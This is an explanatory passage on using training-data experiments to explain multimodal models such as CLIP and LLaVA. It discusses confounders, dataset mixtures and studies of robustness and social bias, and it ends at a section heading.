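# Explaining multimodal models by changing their training data

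## The method and the claims it is used to support

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that handles images as well as text. Some multimodal models match pictures with captions, and others answer questions about a photograph or a chart. They learn these tasks from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. During training, an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights of the model's network, which are millions or billions of numbers, to reduce its errors on a large set of examples. Researchers who want to know why the finished model behaves as it does can therefore study either the network or the examples. In a training-data experiment, they train two or more versions of a model on deliberately different data and compare how the versions behave.

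A model that correctly labels a pencil sketch of a dog may have been trained on many similar sketches of dogs. Or it may have been trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of other animals, and combined what it learned from each. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) ask whether CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, recognises sketches of dogs after training on photographs of cats and dogs plus sketches of cats.

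A good score on dog sketches can't show which explanation is right, because both predict it. Radford, Kim and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. Finding dog sketches among these pairs would show that the examples were available, but not that the model needed them.

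Researchers can test whether a model needs particular training examples by retraining it without them. For example, they build one training set with photographs of dogs and sketches of everything except dogs, and another that adds dog sketches. They train the same kind of model on each set and test both models on dog sketches that neither set contained. If only the model trained with dog sketches succeeds, those examples mattered. If both do about equally well, photographs of dogs and sketches of other things were enough, at least for a model of that size and that much data. The comparison also needs a third model trained only on photographs, because sketched and photographed dogs share an outline, and a model might recognise some sketches without any training on sketches.

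The method is limited because training without dog sketches produces a new model with its own weights. That model's success shows that a model can do the task without those examples, but a model trained on them may still have relied on them.

### CLIP: two encoders and one loss

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder does the same for a caption. A linear projection then maps each output into a shared space, where image and caption vectors have the same number of entries and can be compared using cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

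Training proceeds in batches. A batch of $N$ real image–caption pairs allows $N \times N$ pairings, of which only $N$ are correct. Write $u_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ for the vector of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1, and let $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j / \tau$, where the temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that training also adjusts. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

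$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The fraction on the left is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$ among all captions in the batch. The fraction on the right is the probability of the correct image for caption $i$. The loss falls when real pairs become more similar relative to mismatched ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so a model that rated all pairings as equally similar would have a loss of $\ln 32{,}768$, about 10.4. They chose this objective for efficiency. A network trained to write each caption word by word learned to recognize the categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicted only which words the caption contained. Replacing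 the baseline's objective with the contrastive one made learning another four times faster.

In this formula, the loss depends only on how well CLIP tells the pairs in a batch apart. If a batch contains only one picture of a dog, CLIP can match it to its caption by the object alone, and gains little from representing whether the picture is a photograph or a sketch. If the batch contains both a photographed dog and a sketched dog, and their captions mention the style, representing the style helps CLIP match them correctly. The features CLIP learns should therefore depend on both which images are in the training data and what their captions mention.

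Radford and colleagues also trained both of CLIP's encoders without weights from any earlier model. This makes CLIP convenient for training-data experiments, because researchers can control everything the model learns from by controlling the image–caption pairs.

To classify an image, one turns the candidate class names into captions, such as "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat.", and lets the text encoder compute a vector $v_k$ for each class $k$. For an image with vector $u$, the probability of class $k$ is then

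$$p(k \mid u) = \frac{e^{u \cdot v_k/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{u \cdot v_m/\tau}},$$

and the prediction is the class with the highest probability. This is zero-shot classification. The wording of the captions matters. On ImageNet the template "A photo of a …" improved accuracy by 1.3% over the bare class name, and combining 80 templates added a further 3.5%. Two versions of CLIP are therefore comparable only under the same templates.

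"Zero-shot" means that a model was given no labelled examples from the test dataset, though its training set may still contain similar images. This distinction matters for the dog sketches. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. But Radford and colleagues had collected CLIP's training data by searching for image-text pairs whose text matched one of 500,000 queries, and those queries included the entries of WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its categories. Zero-shot success alone is therefore very weak evidence that a model can handle something new.

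### Multimodal language models: three parts and several bodies of data

A multimodal language model answers in sentences. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built one called LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) out of two existing networks and one new matrix. The image encoder comes from CLIP and supplies a grid of feature vectors, $Z_v$. The language model is Vicuna, whose abilities come from earlier training on text, chiefly from language pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a large body of writing. Between the two sits the projector, in LLaVA a single matrix $W$:

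$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v.$$

The vectors in $H_v$ have the same dimension as the vectors that represent words inside the language model, so the image enters as a run of additional tokens alongside the question. Training then raises the probability of a reference answer with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$, given the image $X_v$ and the instruction $X_q$:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

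Liu and colleagues did this in two stages. The first, feature alignment, used 595,000 image–caption pairs. They turned each pair into a request for a brief description, with the caption as the answer, and updated only $W$. The second, visual instruction tuning, used 158,000 instructions with answers: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 examples of more complex reasoning. In this stage they updated $W$ and the language model together. They kept the image encoder's weights fixed, or frozen, in both stages.

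Three years later, *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents LLaVA's combination of a frozen encoder, a strong language model and a shallow projector as a minimal template. LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, uses a small multilayer network as its projector, according to *Inverse-LLaVA* (2025). *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) distinguishes joint training, which updates every part at once, from schemes that freeze some parts to preserve what they learned earlier.

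These choices determine what a training-data experiment can reveal. With the image encoder frozen, changing LLaVA's instruction data can alter only what the projector and the language model do with the image features, not the features themselves. The phrase "the training data" is also ambiguous for such a model, because it covers at least CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs, the text used to train the language model, the alignment captions and the instruction data. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, wrote the instruction data from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images. If LLaVA answers a question about a picture well, any of these datasets, or some interaction between them, could be responsible.

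Retraining only the later stages takes much less compute than retraining everything, and Liu and colleagues mention quick data experiments as an advantage of their simple projector. But comparisons between models can still be confounded by other design changes. *Inverse-LLaVA* reports a model that skips the separate alignment stage, with its 558,000 examples, and still performs in a similar range to LLaVA-1.5 on several benchmarks. The new model also brings in the image differently, mapping the language model's internal states to the width of the visual features inside the attention layers. The result therefore shows that some design can do without the alignment stage, but not how LLaVA-1.5 itself would perform without it.

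### Two meanings of "probing"

Researchers use the word "probing" for two activities that yield different kinds of evidence. *Vision-and-Language Pretraining* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, uses it for both but distinguishes them. In one, output observation, researchers train versions of a model that differ in some training choice and compare their predictions or scores. The survey's example is 2021 work by Hendricks and colleagues, who pretrained models on different image–text datasets and also varied the attention design and the training objective. Training-data experiments are therefore the kind of output observation in which researchers vary the data.

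Its counterpart, intermediate or internal measurement, examines quantities inside a trained model. Nguyen and colleagues describe one such method from Cao and colleagues. It automatically sorts the model's internal vectors for images and text into two clusters, then checks how closely the clusters match the division into image and text. The closer the match, the less the model has fused the two kinds of input.

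Many papers use "probing" only for the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations, the values its units take for a given input. A probe's results can differ widely from the model's behaviour. On most datasets, according to Radford and colleagues, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 points below that of a linear classifier trained on the same features with the full labelled training set. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, zero-shot classification did worse than a linear classifier trained on one labelled example per class. The features evidently held information about land use that classification by class name did not use, so a test of outputs alone would have underrated what the model had learned.

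A probe can also mislead in the opposite direction, because it is itself trained and may learn the task on its own. Even a property that is clearly present in the activations may play no part in the model's answers. In *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models*, Dang, Huang and colleagues (2024) point to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks as a partial safeguard. These check whether a probe has found structure in the activations or only memorised its task.

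Other reviews define probing differently. *A Review of Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sun, An and colleagues, 2024) divides it into classifier-based and parameter-free methods, and the parameter-free group includes simulated driving scenarios that only test how a model responds. When a paper reports that probing revealed an ability, it is worth checking whether the researchers fitted a classifier or asked the model questions.

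These reviews have no settled category for retraining, and their data categories mostly cover other topics. Sun and colleagues' section on data explainability is about analysing, cleaning and selecting datasets. They put ablation studies, which remove or vary a component to see what difference it makes, under model explainability, including one that compares pretraining set-ups. Dang and colleagues sort the field into data, model, and training and inference. Their data category covers the attribution of outputs to inputs, benchmarks and applications, and they put work on what models acquire in pretraining under training.

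The amount of computing required may be part of the reason. Nguyen and colleagues say that output observation gives immediate practical insight but has the drawback of needing a lot of computing. The largest CLIP model that uses a Vision Transformer, a common image-encoder design, took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors, or about 3,100 processor-days. An experiment at that scale with four data mixtures and three seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a training run) would need twelve such runs, or nearly 37,000 processor-days. An internal measurement, by contrast, can start from a single existing model. Because training-data experiments need so much computing, they often use small models, and extending their results to large ones is a separate problem.

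The two approaches also explain different things. Changing the training data can show how a model came to behave as it does, for example that it recognises a sketch of a dog because its training set contained such sketches. Examining the network's internals can show how the model computes its answer now, for example that certain features respond to a dog's outline in any style. Both explanations can be true of one model, but neither follows from the other, because two datasets might lead to the same computation, and two models with identical scores might compute their answers differently. A training-data experiment gives direct evidence about how the behaviour arose, but claims about the present computation also require evidence from inside the network.

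### Four claims, and what each one adds

Researchers use training-data experiments to support claims of quite different strength:

1. This property of the data changed the behaviour.
2. The change shows that the model learned a given ability.
3. A given mechanism produces that ability.
4. The same holds for a larger or a different model.

Each claim in this list needs a premise that the evidence for the claim before it does not establish, and it is easy to move from one claim to the next without noticing the missing premise.

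The claim about data is the one that the method supports most directly. Let $m(D, r)$ be the test score of a model after training on dataset $D$ with seed $r$. The experiment estimates

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_r[m(D_1, r)] - \mathbb{E}_r[m(D_0, r)],$$

the average difference in score between two datasets over many seeds. To credit that difference to one property, say the presence of dog sketches, one must assume that $D_1$ and $D_0$ differ in nothing else that affects the score, and that the difference is larger than seeds alone would produce. Kempf and colleagues go to some trouble over this. They hold the model, the training process and the distribution of classes constant, keep the datasets comparable in size, test every version on the same images and average over three seeds. Even so, adding sketches to a dataset of fixed size means taking something else out, and the score reflects the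 exchange as a whole.

The claim about ability assumes that the model cannot do well on the test through a shortcut and that nothing irrelevant makes it do badly. With multimodal language models, the usual worry is that the language model could guess the answer from the text alone. The sketch experiments illustrate the opposite problem. Kempf and colleagues suspect that training on sketches of some classes taught CLIP to assign every sketch to one of those classes. A low score on dog sketches might then reflect that tendency more than any inability to recognise the dog. They define the ability in question, compositional generalisation, as accurate classification of *any* new combination of classes and domains that appeared separately in training. A finite test cannot establish this for every combination, so the claim also assumes that the tested combinations are representative of the rest.

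The claim about mechanism needs more evidence than outputs. It also assumes that the researchers have found components that produce the behaviour, rather than components that merely vary with it. The natural check is to alter or disable a component and see whether the ability changes as predicted. Kempf and colleagues look inside their models and find more shared features and circuits across image styles where CLIP generalises well. They conclude that successful generalisation requires this sharing. That is a strong claim, because the same association would appear if another consequence of diverse training data caused both the sharing and the success.

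The claim about scale can be added to any of the others, so the list is not strictly in order of strength. A finding about behaviour might extend to large models even if nobody knows the mechanism in small ones. The claim about scale adds the assumption that the relation between data and behaviour stays the same when the model, dataset or design changes. Kempf and colleagues repeated their main experiment with two other base datasets, two other image encoders and a different contrastive loss, and got consistent results. This is good evidence about different models of modest size but weaker evidence about larger ones, because their biggest base dataset, CC12M, has about 12 million pairs, roughly a thirtieth of the number used to train the original CLIP.

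Radford and colleagues found that CLIP's zero-shot performance improved smoothly with computing power over nearly two orders of magnitude, which is somewhat encouraging. But they found this in one model family, all trained on the same dataset. A training-data experiment measures the gap between two scores, and that gap can shrink or reverse even when both scores rise smoothly.

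## Changing one property of the data and holding the rest fixed

A difference in score between two models can be attributed to one property of their training data only if the training sets differ in nothing else that affects the score. Any second difference that could account for the result is a confounder. Suppose researchers add dog sketches to one training set, taking them from a website with unusually accurate captions. The model trained on that set may do better because of the sketches or because of the captions, and the researchers can't tell which from the scores alone.

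How bad this problem is depends mostly on where the training sets come from. The experiments that need the least compute compare models that other people have already trained, each with its own data and settings. Researchers who train every model themselves can fix the settings, but swapping one whole dataset for another still changes many properties of the data at once. They can narrow the change by replacing only part of a dataset, keeping all the images and rewriting the captions, or generating data to specification. Control improves roughly in that order, but the most tightly controlled datasets also tend to be the least like the web data that large models learn from.

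### Comparing models that already exist

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 released CLIP models, trained on 26 datasets with 55 architectures. They measured social bias with embedding association tests. For a word or picture $w$, a set $A$ of pleasant items and a set $B$ of unpleasant ones, let

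$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b).$$

The effect size $d$ is the mean of $s$ over one group minus its mean over another, divided by the standard deviation of $s$ over both. If the groups are young and old people, a positive $d$ means the model places young people closer to pleasant things than old people. The 26 tests cover race, gender and age, plus comparisons such as flowers with insects. Running them on 131 models gave 3,406 effect sizes.

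Ghate and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts $d$ from the number of parameters, the architecture, the dataset and the dataset's size. The dataset mattered most. Compared with models trained on CC12M, effect sizes were 0.333 higher for models trained on the LAION web datasets and 0.608 higher for models trained on DFN, which a neural network filtered from a larger pool. No architecture family had a significant effect at $p < 0.01$. Ghate and colleagues conclude that the choice of dataset affects bias independently of architecture and model size.

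However, this regression doesn't adjust for training length, batch size or initial weights, which can differ between the teams that released the models. For example, the models trained on a dataset called Merged2B come from a project that starts CLIP training from image representations learned earlier, so the coefficient for Merged2B (0.396) mixes the effect of the data with the effect of the starting weights. Similarly, the coefficient for OpenAI's private dataset includes the effect of anything else unusual about OpenAI's training.

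Ghate and colleagues also grouped the datasets into coarse families, because the fitting procedure did not converge when they entered each dataset separately. Size is hard to separate from family, since CC12M has 12 million pairs and the DFN datasets have billions. The coefficient for size was positive, with $p = 0.037$, which is not significant at their threshold but would be at the more common one of 0.05. Their statement that size is not a significant contributor therefore deserves some caution, especially since Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* that dataset size predicts how closely the structure of CLIP's biases about faces resembles that of human biases.

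The evidence that neural filtering makes bias worse also has problems. The most direct comparison is between DFN and CommonPool, the pool DFN was filtered from, and their coefficients of 0.608 and 0.399 have overlapping 95% intervals. The gap between DFN and CC12M is larger, but CC12M is more than a hundred times smaller, and its creators replaced people's names with a generic token. Filtering may well explain some of that gap, but replacing the names may also have contributed.

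Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, controlled for one of these factors by comparing models with the same architecture. They used 14 CLIP models published by the open project OpenCLIP, each trained on either LAION-400M or LAION-2B. LAION-2B consists of the roughly two billion English pairs in LAION-400M's larger successor. They gave each model 597 standardised portraits, in which everyone wore a grey T-shirt, and eight possible labels, including "human being", "animal" and "criminal". With the larger architecture, ViT-L, moving to the larger dataset raised the probability of the label "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. With the smaller ViT-B models, it lowered the probability by 20% for Black men and 47% for Latino men.

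Because the two datasets differ in more than size, these opposite results may not mean that dataset size affects large and small models differently. Birhane and colleagues note that the larger LAION dataset also covers more of the web and uses a different similarity threshold for keeping an image with its text. Training length probably differed too. Judging by the names of the ViT-L files, one model made 32 passes through LAION-400M, or about 13 billion pairs, while the other processed 32 billion pairs.

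The 14 models also provide fewer independent comparisons than one might expect. Only three of the five architectures have a version trained on each dataset, and the LAION-400M versions come in pairs that appear to be neighbouring snapshots of one training run. For ViT-L, the comparison seems to use only one run per dataset. An earlier audit, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), reported that the score for "human being" halved with the larger dataset, but Birhane and colleagues report that correct use of this label increased for every group. It is hard to say how much of this difference comes from the data, the choice of models, or random variation between runs.

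Measuring the suspected cause in the dataset can strengthen such comparisons. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic detectors and classifiers to label the perceived gender of people in nearly 200 million image regions. They then counted how often each gender appeared in images whose text mentioned a given category. A linear fit on these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion when both were trained on LAION-400M.

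The automatic labels may carry the same stereotypes as the models under study. For gender this problem seems fairly minor, since in a check of 648 images the classifier never labelled someone male whom human annotators had labelled female, or the reverse. A harder problem is that categories with skewed co-occurrence probably differ in other ways too, such as how the images portray men and women. Girrbach and colleagues show that the data contains a pattern that could produce the bias, but testing whether it does would require changing the co-occurrences and retraining.

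### Swapping whole datasets

Researchers who train all their own models don't have to guess what other teams did. In an early example, *Decoupling the Role of Data, Attention, and Losses in Multimodal Transformers*, Hendricks, Mellor and colleagues (2021) trained versions of a model on six datasets and tested how well each could find the image that belongs to a given caption. The model's image and text parts, unlike CLIP's, exchange information in several layers before it predicts whether a picture and a sentence match. On 1,000 test images from Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the version trained on Conceptual Captions ranked the right image first for 41.9% of captions.

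| Dataset | Images | Captions | Source of the text | Word overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| MSCOCO | 83,000 | 592,000 | Annotators | 0.42 |
| MSCOCO-narratives | 83,000 | 230,000 | Narration by annotators | 0.27 |
| Visual Genome | 110,000 | 5.4 million | Annotators describing image regions | 0.82 |
| OI-narratives | 500,000 | 1.3 million | Narration by annotators | 0.25 |
| SBU | 1 million | 1 million | Flickr users | 0.14 |
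| Conceptual Captions | 2.7 million | 2.7 million | Alt-text from web pages | 0.11 |

Larger datasets usually gave better results, but SBU consistently gave worse results than MSCOCO despite having twelve times as many images. Size alone couldn't explain the ranking, so Hendricks and colleagues looked for other properties that might.

MSCOCO and MSCOCO-narratives were the most useful pair because they contain the same images. The model did substantially better with the ordinary MSCOCO captions, so something about the text must be responsible. But the text differs in several ways. MSCOCO has about two and a half times as many captions, and its captions are independent descriptions, whereas the narratives are longer accounts that Hendricks and colleagues split into sentences.

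They suspected that the style of language mattered, and tested this using perplexity. They trained a small language model on the text of each dataset and measured how well it predicted the captions in the test set. For a text of $T$ tokens, to which the language model assigns probabilities $q$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right).$$

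Lower perplexity means the test captions look more like the training text. Among the three datasets with around 100,000 images, perplexity was lowest for MSCOCO, then Visual Genome, then MSCOCO-narratives, and their scores followed the same order. This fits the explanation, but three datasets can be ranked in only six ways, so an unrelated property would match by chance one time in six.

Perplexity did not explain the results for another pair of datasets, SBU and OI-narratives. SBU has twice as many images and lower perplexity on both test sets, yet it gave worse results. Hendricks and colleagues attributed this to noise, meaning captions that don't describe their images. To estimate the noise, they ran an object detector on 3,000 images per dataset and computed the share of caption words that matched the detected labels. The overlap was 0.14 for SBU and 0.25 for OI-narratives, so SBU appeared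 noisier.

However, Conceptual Captions had the lowest overlap of the six datasets, at only 0.11, and was one of the two best. If low overlap means harmful noise, it should have done badly. Its 2.7 million images could plausibly have made up for the noise, but with only six datasets, some combination of size, language and noise could explain almost any ranking.

Alternatively, overlap may be a poor measure of noise. The word "spaniel" in a caption counts as a mismatch if the detector labels the object "dog", and so does every "the" and "with". Visual Genome's overlap may be very high partly because the detector was trained on Visual Genome. A direct test would give the wrong captions to a growing fraction of the images in one dataset, which would change the noise but not the size, the images or the vocabulary.

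Which training dataset works better can also depend on the test, so it makes little sense to call one better without naming the test. A model trained on MSCOCO scored 3.8 points higher on Flickr30k than one trained on OI-narratives when neither had further training, but 2.9 points lower after both had some training on Flickr30k itself.

### Replacing part of a dataset, and the problem of shares

Replacing part of a dataset is a smaller change than replacing all of it, but it cannot change the share of one kind of data alone. The shares must sum to 1, so if one grows, at least one other must shrink.

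Suppose a dataset of fixed size has several sources with shares $p_1,\dots,p_k$, and write the test score as $M(p_1,\dots,p_k)$. Let $b_i$ be the slope of $M$ with respect to share $i$. For small changes,

$$\Delta M \approx \sum_i b_i\,\Delta p_i, \qquad \sum_i \Delta p_i = 0.$$

Now raise the share of source $i$ by $\delta$ and shrink the others in proportion to their size, so that $\Delta p_j = -\delta\,p_j/(1-p_i)$. Substituting this gives

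$$\Delta M \approx \delta\left[\,b_i - \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{p_j}{1-p_i}\,b_j\right].$$

The sum is the weighted mean slope of the other sources, so the experiment measures how much better source $i$ is than the data it replaced. Adding the same constant to every slope would leave the result unchanged, so no experiment at fixed size can measure the value of one source by itself.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A dataset contains sketches, photographs and paintings in shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the slopes for some test are 40, 20 and 10 points. Raising the share of sketches by 0.1 has these effects:

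- If photographs and paintings shrink equally, the score rises by $0.1 \times (40 - 15) = 2.5$ points.
- If only photographs shrink, it rises by $0.1 \times (40 - 20) = 2.0$ points.
- If only paintings shrink, it rises by $0.1 \times (40 - 10) = 3.0$ points.

Adding sketches raises the score whichever images they replace, but the effect of adding photographs depends on what they replace. If the share of photographs rises by 0.1 and the other shares shrink in proportion, the score does not change, because the weighted mean slope of sketches and paintings is $\tfrac13 \times 40 + \tfrac23 \times 10 = 20$, the same as the slope for photographs. If the added photographs replace only paintings, the score rises by 1 point, and if they replace only sketches, it falls by 2. Three research groups could therefore report that photographs help, hurt or have no effect, and each be right about its own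 experiment.

Hendricks and colleagues trained models on a combination of MSCOCO, Visual Genome, SBU and Conceptual Captions, drawing examples either from the whole pool or equally from each dataset. Equal sampling raised the retrieval score on MSCOCO's test images from 26.4 to 37.1. If the pooled version samples by image, as their description suggests, equal sampling raised MSCOCO's share from about 2% to 25% and Visual Genome's from 3% to 25%, while Conceptual Captions' share fell from 69% to 25%. The larger share of MSCOCO is the likely reason for the gain on its own test, but the experiment also changed the shares of two other datasets considerably.

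Researchers can avoid taking anything out by adding data instead. This changes the total, however. Start with $N$ examples and add $m$ more from source $i$. Its share grows by approximately $(m/N)(1-p_i)$, the other shares shrink in proportion, and

$$\Delta M \approx \frac{m}{N}(1-p_i)\left[\,b_i - \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{p_j}{1-p_i}\,b_j\right] + m\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial N}.$$

Adding data changes the proportions in the same way as replacing it proportionally, but also makes the dataset larger. Suppose the dataset in the invented example has 15 million images. Raising sketches from 20% to 30% by addition takes about 2.1 million more sketches, which makes the dataset 14% larger. Photographs and paintings drop to 35% each, even though their numbers stay the same.

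When researchers add data, they also cannot keep training length fixed in every sense. If they keep the number of passes through the data the same, the model trained on the larger set gets more updates, and if they keep the number of updates the same, it sees each example less often. A reasonable control is a second model whose training set grows by the same number of examples, drawn from the original mixture. Removing a source raises the same problem in reverse, because researchers must either accept a smaller dataset or choose replacement data.

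Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022). They trained CLIP models on data from six sources: YFCC (photographs and text from Flickr), LAION, CC12M, RedCaps (from Reddit), Shutterstock and WIT (from Wikipedia). Each set had between 5 and 15 million image-text pairs. They tested the models on ImageNet and four variants of it: ImageNetV2 (new images collected in the same way), ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) and ObjectNet (objects shown from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds).

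Comparing accuracy on sketches directly would not be very informative, since models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on its variants too. Nguyen and colleagues therefore used effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues had proposed in 2020. Take a collection of baseline models, usually trained on ImageNet, and fit a function $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on the variant $D_2$ from accuracy on the original test $D_1$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

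$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{D_2}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{D_1}(f)\big).$$

Effective robustness measures how far a model's accuracy under distribution shift exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict. Earlier work had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers both accuracies but keeps the model on the same line relating them. If that holds, researchers can compare effective robustness across datasets of different sizes without size confounding the comparison.

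No source was best on every variant. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and RedCaps had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. When Nguyen and colleagues mixed 7.5 million pairs from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION, the resulting models fell between those trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone, rather than combining the strengths of both. As they varied the ratio, the line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

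In that experiment, each YFCC pair replaced a LAION pair, so the drop in effective robustness relative to LAION alone could have come from losing LAION data. The researchers therefore also trained on all 30 million pairs, and the models still fell on nearly the same line as the half-and-half mixture. This training set kept all the LAION data, so adding YFCC data seems to have lowered effective robustness. The models were not necessarily worse overall, because a larger dataset can raise accuracy on both photographs and sketches even when the model falls below the line for LAION.

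Later dataset builders have largely taken up the finer-grained selection that Nguyen and colleagues recommended. Ghate and colleagues describe two such efforts. DataComp is a benchmark for comparing ways to filter CommonPool's 12.8 billion web pairs, and DFN trains a network to do the filtering. A model trained on DFN's selection reached 84.4% on ImageNet without labelled ImageNet examples. Builders now have to decide which pairs to keep rather than which websites to combine. Shares remain a problem, because a filter that favours clear photographs of objects reduces the share of everything else.

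### Keeping the images and changing the text

Keeping the images the same removes confounders that come from differences between images. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, used this design to find out why CLIP is so robust. Most ImageNet-trained models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, whereas OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP learns from captions instead of class labels, which many people had reasonably suspected was the reason, but it also differs from those models in its images, training-set size and loss.

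To separate the effect of captions from that of images, Fang and colleagues needed images with both a caption and a label. ImageNet has labels, and many of its images came from Flickr, where users had written titles, descriptions and tags. An older ImageNet release listed each image's web address. They kept the Flickr addresses for the standard 1,000 classes, which left 642,147 images, and retrieved the original text through Flickr. They then matched the images against the standard training set and removed profanity. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, and the text contains the class name for 94% of them.

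They trained a CLIP model on the captions and an ordinary classifier on the labels, with the same type of image encoder. They also trained classifiers on smaller, class-balanced parts of the dataset. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Model and training data | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP, all images, Flickr text | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
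| Classifier, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Classifier, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Classifier, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |
| CLIP, all images, template captions | 50.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |

The classifier trained on all the images beats CLIP everywhere, but it is also much better on ImageNet itself, and effective robustness requires a comparison at equal ImageNet accuracy. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy is 31.5%. Drawing a straight line between the classifiers trained on 30% and 40% of the images gives a classifier with that accuracy expected scores of about 25.3 on ImageNetV2, 11.9 on ImageNet-R, 4.1 on sketches and 6.9 on ObjectNet. By this rough calculation, CLIP falls 1.0 to 1.4 points short on the first three variants and is 2.2 points ahead on ObjectNet, so it shows no sign of the broad advantage that OpenAI's CLIP models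 have. Fang and colleagues conclude that learning from language does not itself make a model more robust.

The CLIP model and the classifier were trained on the same images, but their training differed in more than supervision. They used different optimisers, and the CLIP model made 32 passes through the data in batches of 1,024, while the classifier made 90 in batches of 256. These differences could easily affect accuracy. They matter less for effective robustness if, as earlier studies found, such choices mostly move a model along the line. The conclusion therefore depends on that pattern as well as on the matched images.

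The small size of the experiment is a more serious concern. Trained on fewer than half a million images, the CLIP model gets only 2.7% of sketches right, so any advantage would be hard to detect. Language might also need far more text before it helps. Fang and colleagues partly addressed this by starting from the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million pairs. With that encoder frozen, ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but the model gained no effective robustness. This suggests that a well-trained text encoder is not enough to make the model more robust, at least when the image encoder learns only from these images.

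Replacing the Flickr captions with templates such as "A photo of a dog" raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 50.5%. Since the images, the loss and the model stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the wording of captions affects how well CLIP learns to classify. But the templates did not improve robustness. The model trained on them was less accurate than the classifier on ImageNet-R and on sketches, although it was slightly more accurate on ImageNet.

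Fang and colleagues tested whether CLIP's robustness could come from its training images rather than the captions. They used 15 million image-caption pairs from YFCC, on which CLIP does become more robust than ImageNet-trained models. They first trained an image encoder on the images alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same picture. They then trained a classifier on the roughly 1.7 million images whose captions contained ImageNet class names, so the captions supplied the labels but the model never processed them as language. The classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the variants, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same source, and its effective robustness was similar.

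Fang and colleagues also tested other possible causes of CLIP's robustness. They tried over a hundred combinations of class names and templates, and changing the prompts at test time improved robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would. Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet showed little or no effective robustness, so the type of loss did not seem to be the cause either. MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images, was more robust than the contrastive methods when trained on the same ImageNet pictures, though still much less robust than CLIP. This difference remains unexplained. The training distribution looks like the main cause of CLIP's robustness, but other factors can apparently affect robustness too.

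They go further and credit the *more diverse* training distribution, but the experiments don't establish this. Moving from ImageNet to YFCC changes the subjects, the photographers, the selection process and the frequency of each object, and diversity is only one way to describe these changes. Nguyen and colleagues' results cast doubt on that explanation. Mixing YFCC with LAION presumably gives more diverse data than either source alone, yet it did not produce more robustness than the better source. Later experiments examine which aspect of the images matters, including whether CLIP has simply seen examples that resemble the test images.

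### Building the data from scratch

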